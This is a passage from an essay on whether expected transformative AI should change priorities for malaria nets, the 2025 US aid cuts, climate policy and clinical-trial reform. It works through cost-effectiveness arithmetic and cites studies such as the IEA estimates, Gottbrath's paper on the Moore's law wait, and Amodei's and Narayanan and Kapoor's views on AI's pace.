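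One of them is badly wrong, because a single year's salary would not double a family's welfare for life. If it doubled their welfare for only one year, the gain from cash would be about 0.12, and saving the child would be far better even without AI. The model's useful claim is that the child's own gain grows from 2.77 to 12.15. That growth depends on people surviving transformative AI and sharing in its benefits.

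If everyone dies in the transition to transformative AI with probability c, and survivors' remaining lives are on average m times as valuable as they would have been, saving a child just before the transition is worth (1 − c) × m times as much as usual. At Ord's estimate of one in ten for c, an 11 per cent improvement in the survivors' lives makes up for the risk. If c is one half, their lives would have to be twice as good or twice as long. Someone who expected extinction with 90 per cent probability, and lives of a thousand years otherwise, should still value saving the child more than usual, because the child could expect 100 more years on average instead of the usual 60.

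I would not rely on that last case, and donors shouldn't either, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can justify almost anything.

 

A Congolese child may also gain less than the average survivor. In one future that Coefficient Giving wants people to study, AI takes over call-centre work and outsourced programming, factories move back to rich countries, and poor countries lose their usual ways of getting richer. For the children saved by nets, m could then be below 1 even if the world as a whole were wealthier.

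There is also a philosophical objection that if a successful transition allows people to create as many happy lives as they like, saving one more child beforehand may add little to total happiness. Someone who cares only about that total should therefore give little weight to the child's long future. But most people seem to think the child has a claim to that future, and that creating someone else would not make up for losing the child, just as parents would not accept that a new baby made up for one who had died. On this view, a good chance of a successful transition makes saving lives now more valuable.

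### What the American aid cuts cost

Governments and aid agencies distribute nets to families, and in 2025 the largest donor, the United States, withdrew much of its support. President Trump froze American foreign aid on his first day back in office. By March his administration had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it closed the agency.

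That summer, Daniella Cavalcanti, Davide Rasella and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that cuts on this scale would cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. Using data on 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021, they first examined how death rates varied with USAID funding per person, adjusting for income, health services and fixed differences between countries. High funding was associated with 15 per cent fewer deaths overall and 32 per cent fewer among young children. They then simulated deaths up to 2030 with and without an 83 per cent cut. Their estimate of total extra deaths ranged from 8.5 million to 19.7 million.

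The first step is the easiest to criticise. Aid often rose in the same years that other donors spent more and government improved, and a statistical adjustment may not separate their effects. The study credits USAID with preventing 92 million deaths in 21 years. Even if the agency spent an average of $25 billion a year, which is a high estimate, that comes to less than $6,000 per death prevented. It is hard to believe that an agency that also paid for roads, elections and farming advice saved lives almost as cheaply as GiveWell's carefully chosen nets.

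The forecast also assumed that the cuts would last at full size, but they have been smaller. In 2025 GiveWell found them less severe than the 90 per cent it had first feared. It reported a projected cut of about 50 per cent for fiscal year 2026, and many malaria contracts had resumed. Congress then approved about $9.4 billion for global health in 2026, more than twice what the administration had requested, although the administration may be slow to spend the extra money.

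Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, instead divided the money lost by what each kind of programme typically spends to save a life. They estimated between 500,000 and a million deaths in 2025. *The Lancet*'s forecast averages more than two million a year. The Gates Foundation projected that deaths of children under five would rise by about 200,000 in 2025, the first increase this century. All these figures are modelled because many of the countries do not record most deaths, so the true number may never be known.

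Even the lowest estimate, half a million deaths in a year, is more than seven times the number GiveWell's largest grant is expected to prevent. Charity can't fill a gap of that size. By July, GiveWell (2026) had put about $50 million into needs created by the cuts, while the American government used to spend more than $10 billion a year on global health.

So defending an aid budget can be an excellent ordinary reform. If campaigners preserved 1 per cent of that $10 billion for one year, and the money saved one life per $10,000, they would prevent 10,000 deaths, nearly all of them soon enough that the date of the AI transition would matter little. Conrad points out that global health donors had ample warning. Before the 2024 election, Trump had about an even chance of winning, and most donors had no plan in case he did.

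The damage could also outlast the transition. Coefficient Giving suggests that if AI makes it technically possible to end poverty, the obstacles may become distribution and a lack of political will to pay for it. Clinics, supply chains and experienced staff would then be worth more than they are today, and a government that had dismantled them could not quickly rebuild them.

### What AI work would have to achieve

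The case for nets mostly survives undercutting, but AI work may still outweigh it. At $4,100 per child saved, $1 billion spent on nets would save about 244,000 children. GiveWell gives the death of someone over five about 63 per cent of the weight of a younger child's, so saving those children is equivalent to saving about 390,000 older people. With 8.2 billion people alive, AI work would match this if $1 billion cut the risk of human extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 21,000. This calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would make the required reduction far smaller.

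Whether AI work meets it depends on how large the risk is and how much of that risk can be removed with money. Suppose that $1 billion would double the resources devoted to the problem. Kwa put the share of the problem solved by each doubling at between 1 and 5 per cent, while the unfavourable guess in the first table amounted to 0.07 per cent. Ord estimated the risk at 10 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent.

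| Share of the risk removed by doubling resources | Good done relative to nets, if the risk is 10% | If the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 100 times | 4 times |
| 1% | about 20 times | 0.8 times |
| 0.07% | 1.5 times | 0.06 times |

A donor who accepts Ord's estimate should probably prefer AI work, even if they doubt it can achieve much. One who trusts the superforecasters would have to be fairly optimistic about the work to prefer it, though the superforecasters' record on AI is a reason to trust them less. Both donors also have to believe that the work is more likely to help than to harm. If the field already had $10 billion, another $1 billion would add only about a seventh of a doubling, and every figure in the table would shrink in proportion.

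Surveyors can count the nets over beds in a village, but nobody can observe a fall of 0.005 percentage points in the risk of extinction. This is a good reason to lower an optimistic estimate for AI work, though the estimate would have to fall by 95% to cancel a twenty-to-one advantage.

One of Conrad's readers found it strange that a grantmaker could come to expect AGI so soon and not consider moving to AI. Conrad had wondered about this too, but answered that most grantmakers know their own field and might do worse in AI than someone hired from an organisation already working on it. That is a fair reason for a malaria specialist to stay in the field, but a much weaker reason to keep funding malaria work.

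## Climate policy: whether to wait for AI to solve the problem

On 1 October 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether the world could meet both its climate goals and AI's energy needs. Schmidt answered that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway" and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". A malaria net delivers its benefits within two years, but most climate policies take decades to do so. If AI does solve the problem, much of the effort now going into those policies will have been unnecessary.

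### What Schmidt was betting on

Schmidt was speaking at an energy summit held by a think tank that he funds, according to Disconnect's *Silicon Valley is sacrificing the climate for AI*. ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway* and Business Insider quote him in the same words, including his reason for expecting failure, "we're not organized to do it". He also said that conservation would not be enough. He argued against holding AI back for the sake of the climate. He did not tell governments to stop cutting emissions, although anyone who wants them to wait can use his argument.

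Schmidt was largely right that holding AI back would do little to limit climate change. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *AI and climate change* that data centres cause about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. That is 0.5 per cent of global emissions from burning fuel, so closing every data centre would barely reduce the total. Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, objected that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies. That is a good reason to check Schmidt's claims, but the emissions figure comes from the IEA.

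Schmidt was also right about the most ambitious climate goal, limiting warming to 1.5°C. In 2024 the United Nations calculated that emissions at the 2023 rate would use up the amount still allowed under that goal in less than four years (*1.5C Here We Come*, 2024). Nearly three of those years have passed, and energy emissions rose by 0.4 per cent in 2025, according to BusinessWorld. Evans (2026) reports in Carbon Brief that the IEA thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. Missing 1.5°C is still a poor reason to give up on cutting emissions, because 2.4°C of warming would do more damage than 2°C.

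Other powerful people have since made similar bets. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, predicted that the world would use much more fossil fuel in four or five years, but he still advised anyone who wanted a sustainable future to "lean into AI", as Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) reports. He didn't know whether the answer would be solar, fusion or something else. Sam Altman of OpenAI had already listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs, in an essay that Elsayed-Ali (2025) quotes.

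Officials have been more cautious. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in September that AI could ease the instability and displacement that climate change causes or make them worse, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Dominates Climate Week Discussions* (2026). Laura Cozzi, a director at the IEA, wrote in RiEnergia that people overstate both the risk that AI will greatly worsen climate change and the chance that AI alone will stop it. *AI's Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* (Gearino, 2026) reports that President Trump called concern about either global warming or AI a "hoax". He may therefore be slow to use a climate solution even if AI finds one.

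### When waiting pays

Waiting for a better tool can be the quickest way to finish a job. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, a 1999 paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and fellow astronomers at the University of Arizona, shows when this is true of long computer calculations. It assumes that the computing speed a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, a version of Moore's law. The paper is lighthearted, but its mathematics is sound.

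Suppose a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today. Someone who waits s months can buy a computer that is 2^(s/18) times as fast, and the calculation then takes N × 2^(−s/18) months. Including the wait, the total time is

T = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but shortens the calculation, at first by N × (ln 2)/18 months, where N is the number of months the calculation would take if started now and ln 2 is about 0.693. Waiting therefore leads to an earlier finish only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, so anyone with a shorter calculation should start at once.

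For a longer calculation, the best moment to start comes when the saving from one more month has fallen to exactly one month. Setting the derivative of T to zero gives

s = 26 × ln(N/26)

After the optimal wait, computers are fast enough to finish the calculation in 26 months, however long it would have taken originally. For example, a 41.2-month calculation is best delayed by a year. It then takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started immediately.

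The formula seems to support Schmidt when applied to the climate. Suppose it would take 30 years to replace fossil fuels with today's tools, and AI doubled the possible speed every 18 months. The best plan would be to wait five years and eight months, then replace them all in a little over two years. The world would finish in under eight years instead of 30, and would emit less in total despite the wait.

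But the astronomers could buy only one computer, whereas countries can build solar farms now and switch to something better when it appears. If they started immediately and adopted each improvement, they would finish the same job in 26 × ln(1 + N/26) months, or just under six years, two years sooner than if they waited. A delay helps only where starting now uses up money or time that countries cannot get back, as it might if a government spent its whole budget on today's expensive machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

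Halving emissions also achieves a great deal, unlike finishing half of a calculation. Computers got faster whether or not the astronomers delayed their work. Solar panels, by contrast, became about 90 per cent cheaper during the 2010s largely because manufacturers learned from making more of them, and they made more because governments had subsidised the buyers. Prices would have fallen much more slowly if everyone had waited for them to drop before buying.

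There is also no equivalent of Moore's law for AI's ability to cut emissions, and *Simulations* (2012) warns that Moore's law itself is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

### What the delay adds

Unlike the astronomers' calculation, the climate problem grows while people wait, because carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and much of it stays there for centuries.

Burning fuel releases about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. For a rough estimate of the effect on warming, suppose that these emissions would stay constant without new policies, and that new policies would cut them by another billion tonnes each year until they reached zero after 35 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C.

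| What happens if governments wait for AI | Extra carbon dioxide | Extra warming |
|---|---|---|
| AI ends emissions after 5 years | 13 billion tonnes | 0.006°C |
| AI ends emissions after 10 years | 50 billion tonnes | 0.02°C |
| AI ends emissions after 20 years | 200 billion tonnes | 0.09°C |
| AI never helps, and cuts start 10 years late | 350 billion tonnes | 0.16°C |
| AI never helps, and cuts start 20 years late | 700 billion tonnes | 0.32°C |

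If governments delay climate policies and AI ends emissions when they expect it to, the delay does little harm, because the policies would only have begun to work by then. In that case the harm grows with the square of the delay, so a 20-year wait adds four times as much carbon dioxide as a ten-year wait. If governments wait ten years and AI does not help, the wait adds seven times as much carbon dioxide as it would have if AI had ended emissions in the tenth year. If these two outcomes are equally likely, a ten-year wait adds 200 billion tonnes on average, nearly six years of emissions at today's rate.

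The first three rows make waiting look better than it is, because they are based on the assumption that AI ends emissions overnight. A gas power station built during the wait could run for another 30 years, and its owners would want compensation for closing it early.

AI might also make it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air. At $100 a tonne, well below the current cost of doing this with machines, removing 350 billion tonnes would cost $35 trillion, more than a year of American output. A much richer world might be able to afford that, but it still couldn't bring back people who had died in heatwaves or species that had gone extinct. According to Evans, warming in the IEA's path back to 1.5°C by 2100 peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades.

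### What AI saves and what its data centres emit

The newest official estimates suggest that today's AI could help a little. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035 if factories, vehicles and other energy users widely adopt them. This is 3 per cent of the roughly 450 exajoules the world now uses each year. The agency concludes that AI cannot replace ordinary energy policies.

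In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide adoption of AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes a year in 2035, or about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The estimate excluded any breakthroughs AI might produce. The IEA also warned that there was "no momentum" towards such wide adoption, and that people might cancel some of the savings by, for example, switching from trains to driverless cars.

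The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres' electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The agency expects their emissions to reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, a quarter of the possible savings from AI. But AI could also speed up economic growth, which the IEA estimates would raise energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. That might cancel the whole 3 per cent saving.

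Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, are more optimistic. They estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or about 6 to 9 per cent of the world's current total, mostly in parts of the economy that the IEA's estimate leaves out. Data centres would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes. The savings would come from three sources.

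- Power grids would save 1.8 billion tonnes by forecasting supply and demand better, which would let solar and wind farms deliver up to 20 per cent more of what they could produce.
- Substitutes for meat and dairy would save 0.9 to 3 billion tonnes by becoming tastier and, in the highest estimate, as cheap as the real thing.
- Cars would save 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mainly because more people would share them.

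The figure for power looks generous, because better forecasts can only help a grid waste less of the available wind. More than half of the highest total depends on people changing their diets. In that scenario, substitutes take 27 to 50 per cent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects and any help that AI gives to polluting industries, but they also leave out possible benefits in other sectors.

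Even with all these savings, nine tenths of the world's emissions would remain, so it would be foolish to wait for today's AI to solve the problem. But both studies cover only modest improvements on existing tools, and Huang and Altman are hoping for far more. Someone who expects transformative AI can accept every figure in these studies and still think it will solve the problem.

### Whether AI could do it alone

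Rethink Priorities suggests testing such hopes by listing the steps needed to solve the problem, such as inventing something, making it cheap, changing the law and changing people's habits. It then suggests asking whether AI would help with each step, and whether AI would also help people working against a solution. AI is less likely to solve a problem alone if the solution requires many independent steps. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all four is only 41 per cent.

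AI is most likely to help with invention. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI is already good at searching for new materials. At an American laboratory, it predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual method. Researchers finished years of work in days and found a material that might let batteries use 70 per cent less lithium.

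AI could also make clean energy cheaper, but it could help the very large fossil fuel industry as well. Oil companies can use AI to find and extract oil at lower cost, and one of the IEA's own examples of a saving is a gas power station that runs more efficiently. Fighting malaria doesn't raise this problem, because no industry makes its money from the disease.

The political step looks harder. Haq (2026) reports in *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* that more than 1,700 gigawatts of solar, wind and storage projects in the United States were waiting for permission to connect to the grid in 2025. Connecting them requires no new technology. Software could help existing power lines carry more, but regulators in many places let electricity companies earn a set return on what they build, so they prefer building new lines to buying software. AI can help wind farm developers write permit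 applications, but it can help neighbours write objections just as easily.

Haq, who runs a clean-energy advocacy group, reports that more communities are fighting solar, wind and power-line projects because they fear AI data centres will get the electricity.

Habits may be the hardest to change. Rethink Priorities gives the example of factory farming, which might continue even if AI invented cheap cultivated meat. People have been slow to accept substitutes, and meat companies will use AI to defend their products.

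Some of these obstacles might not matter if clean power became cheap enough. Countries at the UN climate conference in November 2026 failed to agree on a goal for electrification, but many are electrifying quickly anyway because war has made imported oil and gas unreliable. If AI made clean power much cheaper than coal, most governments would probably want it without a treaty. Carbon removal would still need a law, however good the technology became. Removing carbon from the air benefits everyone, so a company that does it has no customer unless a government pays or makes polluters pay.

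### The case for giving climate policy less weight

People who expect transformative AI soon have a better argument than Schmidt's. Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will come after 2050. If AI arrives in the 2030s and goes well, people will face that damage with far more money and far better tools, and if it kills everyone, the damage won't matter. As with the Jones Act, a benefit spread over decades loses most of its value if transformative AI is likely to come soon and none of the benefit continues after it arrives.

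The economist William Nordhaus made a similar case that did not depend on AI. His models gave future damage much less weight than present costs, partly because later generations would be richer. According to Jacobin, the models also assumed a "backstop technology" able to replace all fossil fuels. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, preventing $1 trillion of damage in 2100 is worth only about $55 billion today. Rapid growth from AI would strengthen this argument, although a richer world might not compensate Bangladeshi farmers whose fields are flooded.

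AI work may also matter more than climate policy. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 1,000 from climate change and one in ten from AI. Climate policy is also much less neglected. The world invests more than $2 trillion a year in clean energy, so a donor's next million dollars makes little difference unless it changes how governments or companies spend their money.

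The case for waiting is weakest in assuming that little of the benefit of climate policy now would carry over. AI could sharply increase energy use long before it solves climate change, and the extra power will come from whatever source is easiest to get. By October 2026 American developers had proposed more than 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centres, according to Haq. If all of these plants were built and ran 60 per cent of the time, they would emit roughly 240 million tonnes a year, more than all the world's data centres do now. Most will probably never open, since the IEA expected in April that only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas would be powering data centres by 2030. But if the economy did start growing several times faster, the choice between gas and clean power would matter far more than it does today.

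### Which measures to keep

Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years should therefore be selective about climate policy. Measures hold their value best if they help soon or affect what gets built during a boom.

Repairing methane leaks is a good example of a climate measure that helps soon. Over 20 years, a tonne of methane warms the world about 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, but most of it leaves the air in that time. AI can find leaks in satellite data, though someone still has to make the companies fix them. Closing coal plants near cities helps even sooner, because people immediately breathe cleaner air, and outdoor air pollution kills about four million people a year. Flood warnings help as soon as the next flood comes. Stern and colleagues describe a Google system that uses machine learning to forecast floods up to five days ahead in more than 80 countries.

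Connecting clean power to the grid faster could become more valuable as AI spreads, since slow connections are one reason developers are turning to gas. A carbon price might also have a carry-over factor above 1, because it doesn't require governments to guess which technology will succeed and could pay for carbon removal machines that nobody has invented yet.

Planting forests that will take 50 years to mature loses much more of its value. So does research that would produce nothing useful until the 2040s, because AI might do the same work in months. If transformative AI arrives soon, a national target for 2050 is worth little unless it changes what people build this decade. A nuclear plant that takes 15 years to finish is a poor choice if transformative AI arrives in 2027, but if it arrives in 2050, the plant could supply clean power for about nine years before then.

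## Clinical trials: a reform that AI makes more valuable

Unlike most climate measures, faster clinical trials would probably be more valuable after AI arrives than before, because AI is likely to find many more drugs worth testing, and patients can't get a new drug until someone has tested it on people.

### From a molecule to a medicine

Researchers usually begin by choosing a target, a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease. They look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. In the United States, a company then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the compound in people. This testing has three phases, and the FDA reviews the results at the end.

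| Stage | Main purpose | Average time | Average cost | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Find a safe dose, in tens of people | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs of benefit, in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit and measure the risks, often in thousands | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Review | Decide whether to approve the drug | 1.3 years | – | 91% |

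The times and success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and cover 2011 to 2020. The costs come from a 2016 study by the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues and are in 2013 dollars, though individual trials vary enormously in cost. The four stages take ten and a half years, and about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 reach the market. So for each success, companies start about 13 drugs in Phase 1, seven in Phase 2 and two in Phase 3, which costs roughly $1.2 billion, not counting discovery.

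Suppose discovery takes about four years and trials take about eight. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, and trials account for 95 per cent of what remains. Making discovery a hundred times faster would save only about four more months.

Halving the length of trials would save four years per drug with or without AI, but the reform would be more valuable if AI increased the number of drugs. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and a reform that cut a year from trials would bring each of them forward by a year. If AI led to 500 equally good drugs a year, the same reform would do ten times as much good.

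That assumes hospitals could test them all. If the number of trials stayed the same, AI could increase the supply of new medicines only by choosing better candidates. Raising the success rate from 8 to 40 per cent would produce five times as many drugs, but many promising compounds would never get a trial. Reforms that make trials cheaper would then be even more valuable.

### An AI-designed drug in Phase 3

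Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, designed rentosertib for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills about half of patients within three to five years of diagnosis. AI helped choose both the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and the molecule. Insilico says it needed only about 18 months to get from the target to a compound it could prepare for human trials.

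The first volunteer took the drug in late 2021. GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* describes the next stage, which began in China in April 2023 and tested the drug for 12 weeks. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, by the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and the plausible range for the gain ran from 11 to 186 millilitres. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. The investigators asked for longer and larger trials.

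Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3 in July, and the first patient took a dose in September. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. By then, human testing will have taken eight or nine years, five or six times as long as the AI-assisted search for a compound. Many people diagnosed with the disease this winter will die before they could get the drug. The drug may also fail, as about four in ten do in Phase 3. Insilico's chief executive told reporters that the drug would be "the first and only of its kind" if it beat existing treatment and changed the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

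Some of the delay had nothing to do with biology. Almost two years passed between Insilico's main Phase 2 results, in late 2024, and the first dose given to a Phase 3 patient. In that time a company has to raise money, make the drug and agree on a trial design with regulators, and a better system could shorten at least part of that process.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, expects even extremely capable AI to face such delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, he imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He lists five limits on how much this extra intelligence would help with particular tasks. A laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more geniuses, just as an air force with no spare planes gains nothing from more pilots.

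- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on cells, animals and people take time, and many have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that no one can predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and an AI with good values would respect them.
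- Physical laws are absolute.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits in time, but never all of them. It could invent laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, build better instruments, and help to improve the trial system or create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could compress 100 years into one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

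Amodei thinks trials are slow mostly because they test drugs that barely work. The statistics partly support this, since larger benefits can be detected with fewer patients. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the size of the benefit in standard deviations. A drug with a benefit of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, but one with a benefit of 0.8 needs 25. Amodei also points to the COVID vaccines, which took nine months, and suggests that about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

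Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a campaign for more and better trials, disagrees. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she argues that Amodei confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. A trial of an excellent drug may need few patients to show that it works, but those patients still need time to get better. Showing that a drug is safe can also require many patients. However effective the drug is, a company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000.

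The COVID vaccines were developed quickly partly because the virus was widespread. Pfizer's trial needed only 170 infections among more than 40,000 volunteers to show that its vaccine worked, and these occurred within months. Broken bones are much rarer, so trials of osteoporosis drugs take longer. Teslo reports that Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Experiments on rats predict the results unusually well, so 84 per cent of these trials succeed. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

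This is good evidence that better drug candidates do not automatically make trials quick or cheap. It is weaker evidence about investment, because osteoporosis already has cheap and fairly effective drugs, which would discourage competitors anyway. Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research. For blood cancers, the FDA usually accepts an early marker of success, such as a blood test, in place of survival. Companies invested 112 per cent more in blood cancers than in solid tumours, where regulators accepted such markers only about half the time. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23 per cent.

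If trials stay slow while AI improves drug discovery, companies will tend to pick diseases where trials produce results quickly. A drug that slows ageing might be easy for an AI to invent and still take decades to test.

### What reformers have changed so far

Australia lets most early trials begin once an ethics committee has approved them. The company only notifies the regulator, which can still inspect the trial or stop it. According to *Operation TrialBlazer*, a plan by the US Department of Health and Human Services, Australian trials can start within 70 days of a final protocol. In the United States, companies wait an average of 380 days between first requesting a meeting with the FDA and getting permission to start, compared with 220 days in China, according to a former FDA commissioner cited in Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). The 70-day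 and 380-day figures are not directly comparable because they are measured from different starting points. Australia also refunds a large part of small companies' research spending, which would attract trials even if its approvals were slower.

China reformed its system in 2015 and reduced its backlog of applications. By 2024 companies were registering more than 7,100 trials a year there, 39 per cent of the world total and more than in the United States. Public money for biotechnology probably contributed too, but China's record suggests that a large country can change a slow system within a decade.

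American officials began a similar effort in June 2026. In draft guidance, the FDA said that one good late-stage trial, plus supporting evidence, will often be enough to show that a drug works, according to BioSpace's *HHS Debuts Unprecedented Initiative to Restore American Leadership in Clinical Trials*. The standard used to be two trials. Dropping one could save years, but it would let through more ineffective drugs. At the usual statistical threshold, an ineffective drug has a one in 40 chance of passing one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of passing two.

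How much this matters depends on how good the candidates are. Suppose a trial detects 90 per cent of the drugs that work. If half of the drugs in Phase 3 work, about 3 per cent of those that pass a single trial will be useless. If only a tenth work, a fifth of those that pass will be useless. If AI raised the share that work to 80 per cent, less than 1 per cent of those that pass would be useless. Better drug design would therefore make this reform safer as well as more valuable.

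Other changes aim to speed up the start of testing. FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that Phase 1 trials take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China, though the American figure is a maximum and FDA doesn't specify which Chinese trials the other figure covers. FDA attributes the American delays to unclear rules, which lead companies to submit more data than necessary, and then to slow ethics review, contracting and recruitment. The agency has clarified which manufacturing data it wants before a first human trial. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) predicts that this will save companies 6 to 12 months. In September, FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which universities and research companies help drug developers prepare their applications, while officials review each part as it arrives. The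 acting commissioner has reported strong interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

Nobody yet knows whether any of this works. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer and the Future of US Clinical Trial Access Payment* (2026) notes that most of the June package consists of proposals, non-binding drafts, requests for comment and voluntary pilots.

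The evidence is better for running trials inside ordinary hospitals. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested COVID treatments this way in 2020, with very short forms and few extra procedures. It enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the protocol. Within about 100 days, it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The pandemic made people unusually cooperative, but most of the simplifications would work at other times.

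The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has worked with Teslo's campaign, wants more trials in community clinics. It has also proposed focusing record checks where errors would matter most, paying participants properly, and allowing more trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Officials and legislators have taken up some of these ideas. The health department's inspector general is considering whether rules against kickbacks should let companies cover patients' travel and childcare, Cooley reports. In Congress, a Democrat and a Republican are preparing a bill that would put trials into routine care and borrow from Australia's system, according to *Auchincloss bill would embed trials in routine care, speed FIH starts* (2026).

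### AI as a normal technology

Some researchers expect delays like these throughout the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to be profound but to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates four steps that people often run together. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals and firms decide to use them, and society reorganises around them. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals have learned, with good reason, to be careful with AI.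 A widely used sepsis detection tool, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, performed well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

On this view, AI's effects won't arrive in a single wave, so ordinary reforms have decades to produce benefits. Reform may even become more important, because slow institutions are what stop people from benefiting from AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use drug testing as their example. They criticise optimists for ignoring the delay testing causes, and sceptics for only pointing it out. They want to find ways to make testing faster, and are starting a research organisation to study such bottlenecks.

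In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two men accept that adopting AI "feels like a tsunami" to many people, and they have also tried to explain why. People came to the internet gradually, as computers got cheaper and connections improved, but a new AI model reaches everyone at once, and they immediately have to decide whether to use it. Most then use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

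Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the benefits is more convincing than their account of the dangers. They acknowledge that attackers can use AI to do harm before organisations adopt it. A sudden wave of cyberattacks could therefore arrive even if hospitals took 30 years to reorganise.

### Fast capability and slow change

In November 2026 METR reported on the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

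Narayanan and Kapoor would say this misses their point, since they predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept improving quickly. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and METR's other November estimate, that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, makes that exception harder to ignore. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still thinks the framework is right unless AI learns to improve itself. When he and his colleagues tested leading AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, which is some evidence that this hasn't happened yet.

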